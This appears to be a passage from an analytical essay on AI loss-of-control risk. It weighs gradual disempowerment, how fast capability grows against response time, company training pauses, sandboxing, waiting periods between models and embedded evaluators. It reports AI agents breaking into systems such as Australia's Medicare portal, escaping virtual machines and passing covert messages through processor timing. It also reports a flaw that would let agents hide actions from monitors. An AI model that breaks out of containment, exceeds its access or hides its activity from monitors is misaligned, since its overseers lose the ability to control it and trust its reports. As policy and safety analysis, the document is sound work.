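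Most of this scenario has already happened on a small scale. The July attack grew out of a routine test in which OpenAI gave persistent agents a hard task and let them run. But the step from a dangerous error to a catastrophe is much less certain, because the program would have to do something irreversible before anyone stopped it. Max H thought "something like GPT-6" would probably be sufficient for one, given enough carelessness. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and no catastrophe has followed so far. This hardly refutes the prediction, since nobody can say how much carelessness is enough.

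Max H's argument about the number of people involved is stronger. If 10,000 people run such systems and 99.9% of them would stop a dangerous one in time, ten would not. A gradualist can reply that those ten would have had smaller accidents with earlier models, and that customers, insurers and governments would have reacted. Whether those groups would have had time to react depends on how fast the models improve. One commenter on the post expected progress to be as smooth as Christiano had described, but still too fast for alignment research to keep up.

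### Losing control without an accident

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society if present trends and incentives continue. This loss of control would not require an accident, a single transformative advance in AI, or an openly hostile system.

The argument relies on the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such scenario, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic needs. Because no single system or decision causes the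 loss, most of the protection has to come late in the process, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it but expensive to undo. A company that replaced its AI systems with people would have higher costs than its rivals, and a government that forced its companies to do so might lose business to other countries. People could therefore have decades to notice the trend and still not reverse it. The short plugins post raised the same problem about businesses too dependent on models to switch them off, but here it applies to the whole of society.

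*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a weak point in this scenario. Accounts of this kind assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose their power. But mass unemployment could reduce the demand that pays for AI, or provoke political resistance while people could still vote. Economic usefulness is also not the only source of influence, since pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies although most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on institutions that working people built and still pay for, and nobody knows whether those institutions would last if hardly anyone worked.

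If the scenario is right, it gives reason to doubt that slow change is automatically safe. But it is not a fast takeoff, and it does not make a rapid loss of control more likely.

### Growth compared with response time

For the 2023 argument, what matters is how far capability grows while people respond. If capability doubles every d days and a response takes t days, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

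2^(t/d).

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal gives a real value for t. An OpenAI agent broke in on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report about it on 10 September, 84 days later. With METR's time horizon doubling every four months, or about 122 days, the horizon grows in that interval by

2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6 times.

If progress were ten times as fast, it would grow by

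2^(840/122) ≈ 118 times.

If GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes grew 118-fold, it would reach about seven hours, which is between the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Developers took nearly three years to get that far. At ten times the pace, a government could hear about an intrusion by a model like GPT-4 when the newest models were already like those of early 2026.

Other responses have been much quicker:

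| Response | Time taken | Growth at the present pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels the run that escaped in September | about 3 hours | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| AISI stops its agents after their first action against real people | 3 days | 2% | 19% |
| Australia's government receives the Medicare report | 84 days | 1.6 times | 118 times |
| A legislature passes a law (invented) | 1 year | 8 times | a billion times |

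The billion-fold growth in the last row is absurd. The calculation assumes that progress continues at ten times the present pace for a whole year, and nothing suggests that it could. Nobody has observed that pace even briefly. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old rate, and doubling the pace used here would give 2.6-fold growth over the 84 days.

A model with a horizon 118 times as long is also not 118 times as dangerous. The calculation describes how far newer models could have advanced before outsiders learned what the older one had done. The agent that broke into Medicare did not itself grow stronger between June and September. The 84-day figure comes from a single case and may be unusually long, since OpenAI began its broad review of past agent activity only after the July attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports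 that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Faster progress would also make it harder for each model to check the next. If a company releases a model every two months at the present pace of progress, each one has a horizon about 1.4 times as long as the last. If progress were ten times as fast, each model released on the same schedule would have a horizon 32 times as long, and the older model would check the newer one poorly. The company could keep the steps small by releasing a model every six days, but it would then have only six days to test each one and learn from its use.

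An optimist can answer that AI will speed up the response as well. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, argue that alignment is a hard research problem, so the company's researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. If safety research also went ten times as fast, it would not fall behind. Automated monitoring already speeds up the response in this way, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. But a court case, an election or a year's experience with a product would still take about as long as it does now. Altman and Pachocki seem to accept this, because they also call for an international organisation that could help the world slow the most advanced development when necessary.

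How much slow responses matter depends on how control might be lost. If an agent is breaking into a bank, the bank and the developer need to stop it quickly, and a law passed the following year will not help. If AI systems are improving themselves, the decision may be whether anyone should build the next system at all. Governments and the public, who are the slowest to respond, have a stake in that decision.

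### Can people take control back?

Noticing a problem is useless if nobody will act on it. In 2026 the two leading companies did act several times:

| Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | two weeks, in the summer |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
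| OpenAI | training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI | the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | the first training stage of its next model | at least six weeks, from November |

The two summer measures followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

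OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of copies of its research systems, and they found several ways to reach the internet. The company closed these routes and said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

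Anthropic's delay is better evidence in one respect, because the company says no incident forced it. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company moved staff to safety work, repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also postponed giving its own employees full use of one advanced model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

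These measures refute the simplest version of the fifth assumption, in which companies never stop for anything, but not the more careful version. All the pauses were short and affected models that no customer yet relied on. If the time horizon had stopped growing during the 11 days in September, it would have missed about 6% growth at the present rate, and over six weeks it would miss about 27%. Nobody has had to switch off a model that hospitals, banks or government offices use every day, so the claim that dependence will make this impossible remains untested.

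Competition gives each company a reason to resume early. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the company's September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's complaint that, without shared standards, a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Its delay in November shows that it may still do more than the policy requires, but a voluntary choice by a company that thinks it can wait is a poor guide to what it would do in a close race.

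Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company has really paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. The writer believes the company did postpone something, because it mentioned the delay in its share-sale documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including new models ten days before its shares began trading.

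A company can also withhold a model from the public and continue to use it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' unreleased models were better than any released one at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would protect the public from some forms of the direct route, but the self-improvement route depends on models used inside the laboratories, and fewer people would be able to notice a problem. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

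People also disagree about how much time would be needed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants development to go slowly enough for companies to manage the risks, and thinks good choices can make those risks very small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. If he is right about how hard alignment is, delays of a few weeks help only as preparation for much longer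 ones.

### Withholding control and watching more closely

People could withhold certain kinds of control from models instead of stopping development. OpenAI now does this during training and most evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages and may communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards, which it has not specified, justify wider access.

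Such a restriction would block the form of the direct route seen in July, if the barriers hold. In tests, OpenAI's agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and passed messages by changing data in a processor's temporary memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has dealt with both problems. The restriction does much less to block the self-improvement route, because an agent can write better training software without internet access. It also doesn't protect against a released model with legitimate access to a company's systems.

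Withholding full autonomy after release would mean barring agents from irreversible actions or requiring a person to approve them. People could not approve every decision at the scale of Anthropic's billion a month, so the rule would have to cover a short list of actions, such as large payments or control of a power grid. The rule would block the direct route wherever people followed it, but it would not stop an agent that broke into the power company's systems. Altman and Pachocki say they don't want to automate everything, which they consider unfulfilling and dangerous, but their first goal for OpenAI is an automated AI researcher. Although people are supposed to direct it, this researcher would have much of the control that the self-improvement route requires.

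Amodei's waiting period is aimed at that route. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. A wait of 14 days allows at most 26 generations a year, even if research and training take no time at all, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows between four and six. Applied to the moratorium essay's illustrative timetable, in which the successors take 21 days, 3 days and about 10 hours, the waits change the dates like this:

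| Wait after each new model | Second successor arrives | Third successor arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | day 24 | day 24 |
| 14 days | day 38 | day 52 |
| 90 days | day 114 | day 204 |

The waits between generations could then not shrink towards zero, so the explosion in under a month would be impossible. But, as with a fixed training time, progress would not slow much if each generation were vastly better than the last. A company can also use the previous model to keep improving its models during the wait. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The rule also would not stop a model from causing harm directly.

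OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may surpass people. According to Diario TI, companies would agree on thresholds of ability and cross each one only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A low enough limit would restrict both routes, because both depend on models becoming much more capable. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research or hacking without approaching the limit. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

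Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, and METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. Embedded evaluators don't block either route by themselves, but they shorten the time before someone outside the company's management learns of a problem. This could matter most on the self-improvement route, where the evidence is in private research records and computer use. METR and Redwood Research found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which suggests that outsiders can find faults that staff have missed.

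An evaluator who finds that a company has broken its own waiting rule still needs someone with the authority to stop it. Amodei's proposed legislation would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release. Evaluators could then notice a runaway research programme, and those bodies could reverse it. This arrangement would help much less with a model that a bank has already connected to its payment system, because the evaluators work at the developer and the bank would have to notice the trouble itself.
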